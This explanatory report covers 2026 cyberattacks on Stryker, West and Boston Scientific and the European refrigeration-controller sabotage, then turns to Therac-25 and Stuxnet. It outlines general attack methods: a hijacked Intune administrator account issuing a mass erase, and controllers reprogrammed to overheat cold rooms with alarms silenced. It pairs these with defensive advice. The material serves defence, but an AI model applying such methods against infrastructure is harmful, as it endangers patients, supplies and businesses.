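A large company can't send a technician to every device, so it enrols its laptops and phones in a device-management system. Each device regularly contacts the system over the internet and carries out any instructions waiting for it. If an employee leaves a laptop on a train, an administrator can use the system to erase it, so that whoever finds it can't read the company's files.

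Stryker used Intune, Microsoft's cloud-based device-management system. An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the intruders took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which has the highest level of rights, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices without using any*. The source said they then used the new account to send the erase command to almost 80,000 devices within hours.

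The devices carried out a valid command from a valid account, so there was no flaw in Intune to patch. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, so it was unlikely to block the erase function, which is a normal part of a managed device. Dividing the network into segments wouldn't have helped much either, because each device contacts the management system directly.

Stryker first reported that it had found no malware. It corrected this on 23 March, after investigators found a malicious file that the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity (Stryker, *Customer Updates*, 2026). The file couldn't spread to other machines. It may have helped the intruders stay unnoticed, but according to the available account, Intune's ordinary command carried out the erasure.

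Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed responsibility. It called the attack retaliation for a strike on a girls' school in southern Iran, according to Reuters' *Stryker says manufacturing mostly restored after cyberattack* (2026). Handala also claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, stolen 50 terabytes of data and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. There are reasons to doubt all three claims. Handala's count of erased devices is more than twice the source's figure, and investigators found no evidence that data had left the company. Stryker operates in only 61 countries, according to Singh's *Stryker Cyberattack Disrupts Order Processing And Manufacturing Across Global Operations* (2026).

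The lower figure of 80,000 devices is plausible. Stryker has 56,000 employees, so it would mean about 1.4 devices each, and many people have both a laptop and a phone. But the figure comes from one anonymous source, and Stryker gave no number in its updates.

### How to limit such a command

After the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA worked with Microsoft and Stryker on advice for other organisations. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, the main measures are to give each administrator only the rights the job requires, control the most powerful accounts more tightly, use login methods that a fake website can't capture, and require a second administrator to approve high-level changes.

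The second approval is the most relevant to mass erasure, because an intruder with one stolen account could request an erasure but not carry it out. The rule also has to cover the creation of administrator accounts. Otherwise, an intruder who can create administrators could add a second one and use it to approve the request.

Another simple safeguard would be a daily limit on how many devices can be erased. Even a very large company rarely needs to erase more than a few dozen in a day. If the system allowed 100 a day and required a phone call for more, erasing 80,000 without a call would take 800 days. The limit would occasionally delay an administrator who had a good reason to erase many devices at once, such as an office closure.

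A medicine manufacturer could also keep the computers on its production lines out of the company-wide system, so that an intruder with the head office's administrator account couldn't erase them in every plant with one command. Local staff would then have to update those computers themselves, which takes time and may leave security holes open for longer.

### What stopped at Stryker and what kept working

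Stryker makes artificial hips and knees, surgical robots, hospital beds and defibrillators. The attack disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide. While the electronic ordering system was down, sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Britain's National Health Service said the attack had affected some orders and that an interim ordering system was in place, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

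Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the company couldn't make products for "almost 3 weeks" (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In its updates, Stryker described damage to its internal Microsoft systems but mentioned none to controllers. As at Merck, the loss of ordinary computers seems to have been enough to stop the factories.

Stryker products already in hospitals kept working. The company ran some of its hospital software on Amazon's and Google's clouds, separate from the Microsoft systems the intruders had reached, and some of its products used Linux. Its Mako surgical robot has no network connection, so sales representatives could carry the plan for an operation to the robot on a disc. SurgiCount, which counts surgical sponges, can work without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days. This variety of systems helped, though probably nobody had planned it as a defence.

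Some disruption came from precautions, which can interrupt a service even if the attack didn't affect it. Stryker reported that LIFENET, which sends data from its defibrillators to hospitals, was working normally, but some hospitals or their software suppliers may have temporarily stopped accepting the data. A hospital that has just heard of an attack on a supplier has good reason to disconnect, because it can't immediately check the supplier's assurances.

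Stryker makes some implants to fit a single patient, so nobody can stock them in advance. In the week of 16 March, shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed these implants. Hospitals also postponed some ordinary hip and knee replacements. For someone with a painful hip, a few weeks' delay is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. Stryker didn't publish the number of delayed operations or report what happened to the patients, so the medical harm is unknown.

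Sales figures roughly show which products the stoppage affected most. Stryker (2026) published half-year results on 30 July, and subtracting second-quarter sales from the half-year total gives first-quarter sales.

| Business | Sales, first quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Change in the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (mainly beds, stretchers and defibrillators) | $902 million | −5% | +13% |
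| Endoscopy | $868 million | 0% | +12% |
| Hips | $460 million | +4% | +3% |
| Knees | $670 million | +5% | +8% |
| Trauma and extremities | $1,035 million | +10% | +12% |

Sales of trauma products, such as plates and screws for broken bones, grew almost normally. Surgeons can't put off these operations for long. But Stryker makes many of its beds to order, so it had none of those to ship when production stopped. Its finance chief, Preston Wells, said the effect also depended on how much stock was already at customers' sites. The table can't show how many operations took place, because the attack also delayed the recording of some sales.

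Stryker had restored most of its sites and critical production lines by 26 March, and its factories were fully operational in the week of 1 April. On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, it reported that ordering and distribution were also fully working, according to MedTech Dive. The later recovery of ordering and distribution probably explains why Lobo said in April that Stryker had gone almost three weeks without production, but in July that it had been "knocked out for almost an entire month".

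Stryker's customers were still waiting for beds in late July. The company had a "tremendous number of orders" to catch up on, and Lobo expected the backlog to reach a manageable level by the end of September, MedTech Dive reported.

The erased computers needed their software reinstalled, as Merck's had, unlike most of those that crashed after the CrowdStrike update. A device-management system can do much of this remotely, but only after the company has removed the intruders from that system.

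### What the attack cost Stryker

Stryker's sales grew by 2.4 per cent in the first quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. The company had forecast growth of 8 to 9.5 per cent for the year. If the first quarter had grown at that rate, sales would have been higher by 5.6 to 7.1 per cent of the previous year's $5.87 billion, or

0.056 × 5,870 ≈ $330 million to 0.071 × 5,870 ≈ $420 million.

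This estimate of lost or postponed sales is less than Stryker normally sells in a week, even though its factories were idle for nearly three weeks. Hospitals evidently kept using products already on their shelves or in Stryker's warehouses.

The effect on profit is harder to isolate. Adjusted earnings fell by 8.5 per cent to $2.60 a share, but tariffs and higher interest costs contributed to the fall. In the second quarter, Stryker recorded $70 million of special costs under "other charges", up from $12 million a year earlier. Repairs after the attack may account for some of that, but the company didn't break the figure down.

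At first, Stryker expected to make up most of the lost sales during the year and kept its forecast. Second-quarter sales rose by 9.4 per cent, which supported that view. But in October Stryker (2026) cut its growth forecast for the year to between 6.5 and 7 per cent, without attributing the cut to the attack. According to *Stryker Aktie* (2026), a German investor report, an analyst at the bank Needham pointed to a slower market for orthopaedic products and trouble introducing new planning software. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole shortfall to the attack.

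### West and the stopper in the vial

A vial of injectable medicine needs a stopper that keeps microbes out, lets a needle through and doesn't react with the contents. West makes these stoppers, along with seals and self-injection devices. Its customers include makers of diabetes and obesity medicines. The company has 26 factories and delivers over 41 billion components and devices a year, according to West Pharmaceutical Services (2026). That is about 112 million a day, or roughly five a year for every person on Earth.

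The figure shows the scale of the business, but it isn't a market share. A single vial can use two components, a stopper and a seal, and the total includes many different products. A particular medicine may also depend on West more than a market share would suggest. The stopper touches the medicine for months or years, so a manufacturer tests the two together and describes the stopper when it applies for approval. Switching to a competitor's stopper usually requires new tests and the regulator's agreement, so a plant that runs out can't simply buy another brand the same week.

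West detected an intrusion on 4 May 2026, according to Reuters, and confirmed three days later that it was a major attack. The intruders had stolen data and locked systems, which is typical of ransomware attacks. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment. West took its systems offline worldwide, called in outside specialists and told the police. On 20 May it reported that manufacturing, receiving and shipping were running again at all its sites.

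The intruders reportedly disabled Stryker's machines, while West's own decision to disconnect probably caused part of its stoppage. A worldwide shutdown halts factories that the intruders may never have reached, but it can also save the company from rebuilding everything. Merck had no time to make that choice in 2017. West was back within 16 days, sooner than Stryker, but two cases are too few to show whether the early shutdown was the reason.

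The stoppage did not visibly reduce West's sales. Before the attack, the company had forecast $830 million to $850 million for the second quarter. It reported $872.3 million, well above both that forecast and the $836.8 million that analysts expected, according to Associated Press' *West Pharmaceutical* (2026). If West had sold nothing for 16 days, more than a sixth of the quarter, and never caught up, it would have missed about $150 million of sales. Either some plants stopped for much less than 16 days, West shipped from stock, or it made up the lost production before the end of June, and probably more than one of these happened.

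### Why no drug shortage came to light

There were no reports of a drug shortage caused by the attack on West. The best-documented explanation is that the disruption was short. The whole company could have been out of full operation for at most sixteen days, and some sites may have restarted earlier. The quarterly sales also make a large, lasting gap in deliveries unlikely, but they are an imperfect measure because strong sales of expensive injection devices could hide a shortfall in one cheap stopper.

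Stocks of stoppers at West's customers probably helped too, but there is little direct evidence of how large they were. Mordor Intelligence's 75-day average for safety stocks isn't specific to stoppers. A filling plant with a 60-day stock would still have had enough for 44 days after 16 days without deliveries. A plant with a 10-day stock would have had to stop filling for six days, though it might still have had finished vials to sell.

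Rebuilding a stock takes much longer than using it up. If West then delivered 10 per cent more stoppers than the plant used, replacing the missing 16 days' worth would take

16 / 0.10 = 160 days,

or until late October. A second stoppage in the summer would have found the plant with less in reserve. The plant with 60 days' stock could survive three such stoppages in a row, but a single one of more than two months would stop it.

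An order backlog protects the supplier more than it protects patients. The supplier can make and sell the delayed products later, as Stryker did with its beds, but customers have to wait for them. West may have had a similar backlog in May, and filling those orders would help explain its strong quarter, but the sales figures don't show whether it did this or shipped products it already had in stock.

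Missing data could hide a small shortage caused by the attack on West. Vials still have to be tested, released and distributed after they are closed with a stopper, so if West failed to deliver stoppers in May, pharmacies might not have run short until the summer or autumn. By then, few people would have connected the shortage with an attack in spring. A drug maker that reports a shortage may also give "manufacturing delay" as the reason without naming the supplier. A large shortage across many injectable medicines would have been hard to miss, and the link to West easy to guess, but a few weeks' delay to one hospital medicine could easily have gone unexplained.

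If West's plants had stopped for three months, the result might have been very different. Several competing makers of the same medicine could have run out of stoppers at about the same time. They would then have been unable to replace each other's output, even if they had separate factories, computers and staff. When Merck had to borrow vaccine in 2017, its competitors' factories were still running.

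### Boston Scientific in August

A third large supplier, Boston Scientific, which makes stents and pacemakers, disclosed on 26 August that an attack had disrupted its operations worldwide and its ability to process and ship orders (Zipp, 2026, *Boston Scientific’s ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack*). The attack also affected manufacturing, according to KSL's *Boston Scientific says cyberattack likely to hurt 2026 sales, profit*. Intuitive Surgical reported a security incident in March and Medtronic in April, so at least five medical suppliers had such incidents within six months, though not all of them stopped production.

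The financial damage at Boston Scientific looks more lasting than at West. On 8 September the company abandoned its sales and profit forecasts for the third quarter and the full year, according to Reuters' *Boston Scientific says unlikely to meet 2026 sales, profit forecast after cyberattack* (2026). Third-quarter sales still rose by 1.5 per cent, to $5.14 billion. But the company expected fourth-quarter sales to fall by 1 to 3 per cent, as Asianet Newsable's *BSX Stock Crashes To 4-Year Lows* reported, and cut its forecast for the year's growth from between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent to about 4.25 per cent. It is unclear how much of that came from the attack, because the company's shares had been falling heavily all year.

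## The attacks on refrigeration controllers in 2026

Stocks protected patients when Merck and West had to stop production. But many injectable medicines must be kept refrigerated, so an attacker who can control the refrigerators can ruin the stocks. In October and November 2026, attackers remotely made refrigerators and freezers heat up at hundreds of sites in Europe. Nearly all the sites sold or processed food. Three belonged to the French blood service, which moved its plasma in time and lost none.

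### How a refrigeration controller works

A cold room's controller runs the compressor whenever its sensor measures a temperature above the setpoint. According to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*, a shop or warehouse with many units usually also has a supervisory controller that manages the units' own controllers.

Moisture from the air freezes on the cooling coil and gradually blocks airflow. The controller therefore stops cooling from time to time and warms the coil, often with an electric heater. This defrost cycle normally ends after a set time or when a second sensor shows that the coil is warm enough, so the room warms only slightly. But if someone removes the time limit and raises the coil temperature at which the cycle ends, the heater stays on.

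The controller also raises an alarm if the room stays too warm for too long. Many owners leave maintenance to a refrigeration contractor, who wants remote access so that a technician can check an alarm or correct a setting without a long drive. Anyone who gains that access may be able to change the setpoint, the defrost cycle and the alarm limits together.

### What warming does to medicines and blood

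How much time staff have to react depends on the product.

| Product | Usual storage | Tolerance of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 2 to 8 °C | Most brands keep for about four weeks below 25 or 30 °C |
| Oral polio vaccine | Frozen, or some months at 2 to 8 °C | About two days at 37 °C |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 2 to 8 °C | About a month at 37 °C, but freezing ruins it |
| Red blood cells | 2 to 6 °C | Hospitals often discard bags after 30 to 60 minutes out of the refrigerator |
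| Plasma | −25 °C or below | One to five days in a refrigerator after thawing |

These limits allow for ordinary accidents, such as a door left open or a broken compressor. A refrigerator at 50 °C is well outside them. Some vials might still be good after a night at that temperature, but a wholesaler can't sell them without evidence that they are.

Frozen products warm slowly because of their mass. Suppose that a cold room holds a tonne of plasma at −30 °C and a 3-kilowatt heater stays on. Each kilogram of frozen plasma absorbs about 2 kilojoules for every degree, so to reach −25 °C the plasma has to absorb

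1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 kJ,

which the heater supplies in just under an hour. To thaw it all would take the heater more than a day. In practice the bags nearest the heater would warm first, and some heat would leak in from outside. Even so, staff who respond within a few hours could find plasma that is still frozen solid but has been above its permitted temperature.

### From August to November

The first suspected cases in the United States date from August, when freezers malfunctioned at shops on at least six military bases. The Defense Department treated the faults as suspected hacking, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers US government technology, but reporters couldn't establish whether investigators had found a cause. Earlier in the year, attackers reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers at an Israeli food processing company and destroyed its compressors, according to the trade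 publication Cooling Post.

The French attack happened overnight from Sunday 11 to Monday 12 October, so some reports date it to the 11th and others to the 12th. The attackers started defrost cycles with no time limit, raised the defrost temperatures and switched off the temperature probes' alerts, according to Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados*. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, and shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The French government counted at least 15 fires, and the prosecutors counted about 20. One supermarket with another make of controller lost its chilled stock the following night.

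Early counts of the affected shops were low because chains were still checking. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) gave 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and nearly 100 from the Coopérative U chain. Later reports put the total above 400. The figure of about 700 comes from a report that French security agencies published on 9 November, and includes butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories as well as supermarkets. France has about 10,000 supermarkets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), so even if all 700 sites had been supermarkets, 93 per cent of the country's supermarkets would have been unaffected.

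Estimates of the losses are rougher. The Los Angeles Times reports that Intermarché alone lost "tens of millions of euros", but Menow's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* cites the foreign ministry as giving a similar sum for all the spoiled food. The ministry's account is more plausible, since Intermarché had only some of the affected shops.

The second wave came on the night of 1 to 2 November. The Korea Times' *French blood banks face cyberattack, no blood damaged* (2026) lists seven countries with problems that Monday, from Ireland to Estonia, and four more on Tuesday. Including France, it mentions 12 countries. Other reports counted six or nine because they appeared earlier or left France out, and some add Portugal or Greece. The second wave affected more countries than the first but far fewer sites, more than 100 according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket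 refrigerator hacks*.

Some of the sites attacked in November lost nothing. In Estonia, the cybersecurity authority had warned shops in advance. Attackers set the refrigeration at one supermarket to 50 °C, but its service company reacted quickly. Staff at a British fruit and vegetable wholesaler saw a refrigerator switch to defrost and unplugged it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain Quietly Plugs Supermarket Freezer Hole After Hackers Cooked Fridges Across Europe* (2026), which cites the security news site The Record.

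### Why so many sites were vulnerable

The attackers needed to understand only a few products. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, confirmed break-ins to two series of controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss and one product line from the American company Copeland and its Italian brand Dixell (Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération*).

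Many of these controllers were also directly reachable from the internet. The security company IPinfo scanned for Danfoss control panels on 6 and 7 October, days before the attack, and found 1,331 in France and 1,197 in 72 other countries and territories combined (*Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, 2026). Of the French panels, 85 per cent ran software with known security flaws, and Danfoss no longer supported 527 of them. The share with known flaws was almost the same elsewhere, at 84 per cent, but France had more exposed panels, which probably made it an easier target for an attack on this scale.

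Shop owners may not have known that their controllers were exposed to the internet. Coopérative U got its Danfoss equipment through its refrigeration contractors rather than from Danfoss. Contractors often connect such equipment through a separate mobile modem, which bypasses the shop's firewall and IT staff (*Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* (2026) found that Copeland and Dixell manuals advised installers to make the controllers reachable from the internet and treated a virtual private network, an encrypted connection for authorised users, as optional.

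Convenience can weaken a login, as it did in two other Copeland models, the E2 and E3. Researchers at the security company Armis accidentally crashed a controller while testing equipment at a large retailer, investigated, and reported ten flaws in 2025. One was an administrator account for maintenance contractors whose password changed daily in a predictable way. Josh Weaver, Copeland's vice president of software, said customers had asked for repeatable passwords. Combined with a second flaw, the account would have let an intruder change settings, lock out the owner and replace the controller's software, according to Jacobs in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*. About two-thirds of North American grocery shops use Copeland products, though not all use these models. Copeland released fixes, and there was no evidence at the time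 that anyone had exploited the flaws.

ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told a French Senate committee that the attackers of 2026 hadn't used the flaws in newer Danfoss controllers that the security company Claroty had published in August, two months before the French attack. Several news reports had assumed that the attackers used similar bugs. In Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Strubel blames controllers connected directly to the internet, weak passwords and similar basic failings. If he is right, a shop that had installed every update could still have lost its stock. As at Stryker, the attackers used an ordinary function of the system, which would have worked for them even if the software had no bugs.

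Britain mostly uses controllers from a different manufacturer, Resource Data Management (RDM), and largely escaped. This was partly luck, because in late October a specialist found a serious flaw in RDM's controllers too. Retailers, security firms and government bodies then took thousands of the devices off the open internet, and RDM released a fix, according to Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers*. RDM objected to comparisons with the controllers in mainland Europe, saying an attacker would have needed to get hold of a piece of its hardware. The different equipment gave Britain several weeks to prepare, which the French shops never had, though smaller cold-storage firms may still have been exposed in late November.

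Strubel told the senators that laboratories and pharmacies that store vaccines also use this type of equipment. He said work to protect those refrigerators had been very effective, though he gave no figures.

### How the blood service saved its plasma

The French blood service, the Établissement français du sang (EFS), supplies more than 1,900 hospitals. Early on 2 November, attackers changed settings in cold rooms at three of its sites. The rooms held blood samples for health monitoring, plasma for transfusion and plasma for making medicines. Manufacturers need many months to turn donated plasma into medicines such as antibodies and clotting factors, so a large loss of plasma could have affected patients long afterwards.

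The French weekly Le Canard enchaîné reported a setting of 110 °C for rooms normally kept at about −30 °C. Some headlines reported this as the temperature of the rooms or the blood. The EFS confirmed only that someone had set the temperature and defrost thresholds very high, and nobody has established how warm the rooms became, as IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* points out.

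An on-call technician noticed the temperature rising during the night, and staff moved the products to other sites. Blood collection and distribution continued as usual. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026), the EFS credited its monitoring and alarm systems. The two accounts are consistent if an alarm alerted the technician.

Those alarms seem to have been at least partly independent of the altered controllers, though this is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware noted that the EFS's own monitoring caught the problem, rather than the equipment supplier's. The EFS's alarm probably had its own limits, because an alarm that relied on the controllers' new thresholds would probably not have gone off while the plasma warmed from −30 to −20 °C.

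But an alarm with its own limits may still get its temperature readings from the controller, in which case it would fail if an intruder falsified them. Claroty found that flaws in Danfoss and Copeland controllers could have let an attacker interfere with the cooling while the system still reported normal temperatures, according to Food & Drink Business. Stuxnet, malicious software found in 2010, had already hidden damage to industrial machines from their operators. It is unclear from the EFS's public account whether its alarms had their own sensors, so the account doesn't prove that they would have caught such an attack.

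A fully independent alarm has its own sensor, battery and phone connection, and no link to the contractor's network. A pharmacy can buy a simple one for much less than the vaccines in a large refrigerator may cost, but it also has to choose someone to answer the alarm at night. Both waves of attacks in Europe began overnight from Sunday to Monday, when many shops were closed, and in France the attackers had silenced the controllers' alerts. Many supermarket staff found the damage only when they came to work.

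The blood service also needed other cold storage for the plasma. Only three sites were affected, so others could take it. Press reports and Infosecurity Magazine's *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C* identify the equipment supplier as the Dutch rental company Coolworld. The supplier said the incident affected a limited number of its units and involved another company's component. If most of the country's plasma stores had used that component, their alarms might still have gone off, but staff would have had few working cold rooms to move the plasma to.

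### Safeguards and the US warning

On 5 November, five US agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the health department, published a fact sheet on attacks against refrigeration and cold-chain monitoring systems. Most of their advice was meant to keep intruders out. They recommended that owners take controllers off the internet, change default passwords, separate the controllers from office networks and replace unsupported equipment. They also warned that an attacker might hide the current temperature from staff.

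Owners should set limits on the devices that the main controller directs, so that these stay within a safe range whatever command they receive, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems*. This would reduce the damage after a break-in. For example, a freezer's own small controller could refuse any defrost temperature above 20 °C or any cycle longer than 45 minutes. Normal defrosting would continue, but a command for 110 °C would have no effect. The limits offer little protection if the intruder can also change them.

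Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health care companies share security information, recommended safeguards that software can't override. In KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026), its security chief, Errol Weiss, recommended hard-wired mechanical cutoffs and independent temperature alarms. Such a cutoff, known as a hardware interlock, might be a thermostat that disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature. Someone would have to go to the cold room to change that setting.

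Such a cutoff would probably prevent most of the fires and make the room warm more slowly, but it can't force the compressor to run. An attacker could still switch off the cooling and let the room warm up. A vaccine refrigerator also needs protection against cold, because freezing can ruin some vaccines without visible damage. Cutoffs mainly give staff more time, so owners still need an alarm and a plan for moving the stock.

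Taking a controller off the internet also creates a risk, because the contractor stops receiving its readings and may not notice an ordinary breakdown. Breakdowns endanger a pharmacy's vaccines much more often than sabotage does. French officials advised owners to check their insurance terms before cutting the contractor's data feed, according to Imaz Press' *Cyberattaque contre la chaîne du froid* (2026). They recommended restoring remote access only through a protected connection. Health-ISAC also advised training staff to take manual control of equipment.

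Many owners acted quickly. By 5 November the number of affected Danfoss and Copeland controllers visible on the internet had fallen by 53 per cent, according to data from the scanning company Censys in Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The fall was faster in France, where only 316 of IPinfo's 1,331 Danfoss panels were still online on 14 October, a drop of 76 per cent in about a week. These counts are good evidence that the danger shrank, but some of the missing controllers may have been unplugged rather than put behind a secure connection, and their owners may plug them in again after the scare. By Censys's count, nearly half of the controllers were still exposed three and a half weeks after the French attack.

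In late November, Danfoss disclosed another serious flaw in some of its newer controllers. An outsider could exploit it without logging in, and Danfoss had no fix ready, so even owners who had installed every update could be vulnerable. The company told them to keep the devices off the open internet and use a stricter security mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*.

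### Who was responsible

On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. French agencies linked the servers used in the attack to earlier probing of other industrial equipment. They also found traces of Persian text, and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. The shared servers are stronger evidence than the Persian text, which somebody else could have planted. *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) reports that a media channel connected to the unit had publicised the attack on 13 October. Paris prosecutors asked for international arrest warrants, but no court has tested the evidence, and Iran rejects the accusation.

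The French report doesn't cover the November attacks, including the one on the blood service. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for them, but Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told the American broadcaster NPR that such groups often claim incidents they didn't cause. A security firm recorded attempts to log in to Danfoss equipment in late October from networks that Russian attackers had used before. Those networks belonged to hosting companies known for tolerating criminals, so other attackers could have rented them too. Some later articles attribute both waves to Iran, but the similar method is weak evidence for that, because by November the press had explained how the October attack worked.

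There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. NPR reported that attackers in general increasingly use AI to find weaknesses and understand unfamiliar machines, and that AI agents carry out at least part of many recent attacks. AI may have helped in these attacks too, but if Strubel's account is correct, people could have carried them out with ordinary tools.

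## Therac-25, Stuxnet and Triton: software that makes machines do the wrong thing

When a machine stops, staff soon notice, and the loss is often limited to what it was working on. A machine that keeps running with the wrong settings can do more harm, because people keep using it. When attackers changed refrigerator settings in 2026, anyone who opened a door could feel that it was warm inside. The faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the sabotage of an Iranian uranium plant were much harder to notice. At a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, attackers tampered with the safety system, but an automatic shutdown exposed the attack before it caused any known physical harm.

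### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. It produced X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, which required a beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

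The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that worked independently of the software. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and government records to reconstruct what followed. There was never an official investigation, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, so parts of the story are missing.

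AECL installed only 11 Therac-25 machines, and six overdoses are known. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, perhaps twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
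| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

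Both accidents in Tyler happened when an experienced operator corrected a typing mistake. She had entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, so she moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine was already setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and the program checked for corrections only at the start. Another part of the program did register the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed an electron treatment, but the beam had the strength for X-rays.

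This was a race condition, like the one behind the AWS outage of 2025. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years without triggering it, because it occurred only when an operator made a particular correction very quickly.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students practised on the machine, then not at all for months. Some of the students' unusual corrections triggered the bug. Nobody received an overdose, because separate interlock circuits kept the beam from coming on. The two machines differed in other ways too, but this is persuasive evidence that the interlocks would have saved lives in Tyler.

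The Therac-25 case also shows how faulty software can appear safe. AECL had reused parts of the software from its older machines, where hardware safeguards had kept errors in the software from doing much harm. A medicine maker could make the same mistake if it copied a control program from an old production line to a new one with fewer mechanical safeguards. As Leveson and Turner argue, safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs, so years of safe use in one system are little evidence that a program will be safe in another.

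The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause, so correcting the Tyler bug alone wouldn't have prevented it. The program counted its passes through a test routine and checked the turntable only if the count wasn't zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient.

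### Why it took so long to believe the patients

In the first Tyler accident, the display understated the dose. It showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator saw the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual didn't explain. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again as the patient was trying to get up. The room's video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Staff elsewhere were also used to harmless interruptions. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine sometimes showed 40 dose-rate faults in a day.

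AECL had more information than any of the hospitals but drew the wrong conclusions. After the Hamilton accident, its engineers suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. They couldn't reproduce the fault, yet the company claimed that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When staff in Yakima asked about their first patient's burns, AECL replied that the Therac-25 couldn't have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital believed this and looked for other explanations, even X-raying the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the pattern on her skin.

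The company's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason. Such a figure may be reasonable for a random hardware fault, but it does not apply to a bug that appears whenever someone types quickly enough.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the first accident and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The clinic started using it again on 7 April 1986, and the second overdose came four days later. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. After some practice they could type fast enough to produce the error at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager told them that the typing had to be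 fast.

After a Therac-25 accident, the clinics in Hamilton and Tyler each treated other patients on the machine later the same day. If it had simply crashed, it would have treated nobody until a technician repaired it. Hospitals didn't have to report such accidents at the time, so each clinic heard about accidents elsewhere only informally, if at all.

In February 1987, American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment on the machine, and the pause lasted until August. AECL corrected the known bugs and added hardware, including an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The circuit was the more valuable change because it also protected patients from bugs that nobody had found.

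Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software errors alone. In their view, poor follow-up on reports, unrealistic risk estimates and misplaced confidence in the software also contributed. They add that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements rather than in the code, such as overlooking a situation the machine will encounter.

### Stuxnet and the false readings

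The Therac-25's misleading display was an accident, but the creators of the Stuxnet malware deliberately hid what it did from operators. Its likely target was the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a removable drive.

One version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe a sequence that ran them too fast for 15 minutes, returned them to normal speed for about a month and then slowed them down for 50 minutes. Stuxnet also turned off the warnings that should have alerted the operators. The long intervals made the cause harder to find, because the centrifuges would usually be running normally when an engineer checked them.

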